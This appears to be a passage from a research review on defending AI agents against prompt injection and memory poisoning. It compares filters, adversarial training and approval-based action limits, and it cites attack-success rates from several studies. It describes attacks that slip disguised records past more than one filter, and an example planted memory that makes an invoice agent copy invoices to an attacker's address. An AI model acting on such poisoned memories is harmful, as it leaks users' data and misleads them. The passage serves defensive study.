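Here, any attack that gets through the filter counts as a success against the filter alone. Multiplying 20% by 16% gives an expected ASR of 3.2%, but the combined rate is three times that because the same disguised attacks get past both defences. An attacker who used only disguised records would succeed 48% of the time. Adding a second filter that looks for the same signs might help very little.

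Limiting the agent's actions complements adversarial training better, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For example, an invoice agent could require the user's approval the first time it sends anything to a new address. The user would have to approve the accountant's address once. If an attacker planted a false preference for copying invoices to another address, the user would see an approval request before the agent sent anything there. This wouldn't stop poisoned memories that lead the agent to give the user false information or favour one product over another.

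Training the model can also protect a defence outside it. An attack can start to poison SED only if the agent follows the first injection. Noor and Jiang found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections they tried, so SED had no harmful episode to learn a bad rule from. They didn't test an adversarially trained model, but one that resisted the injection would block the attack in the same way, though the judge could still make mistakes of its own.

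Leong didn't test combinations of the six defences. The closest evidence comes from prompt injection. In Google's calendar test, Gemini 2.5 with both adversarial training and a warning did only slightly better than the older model with the warning but without adversarial training.
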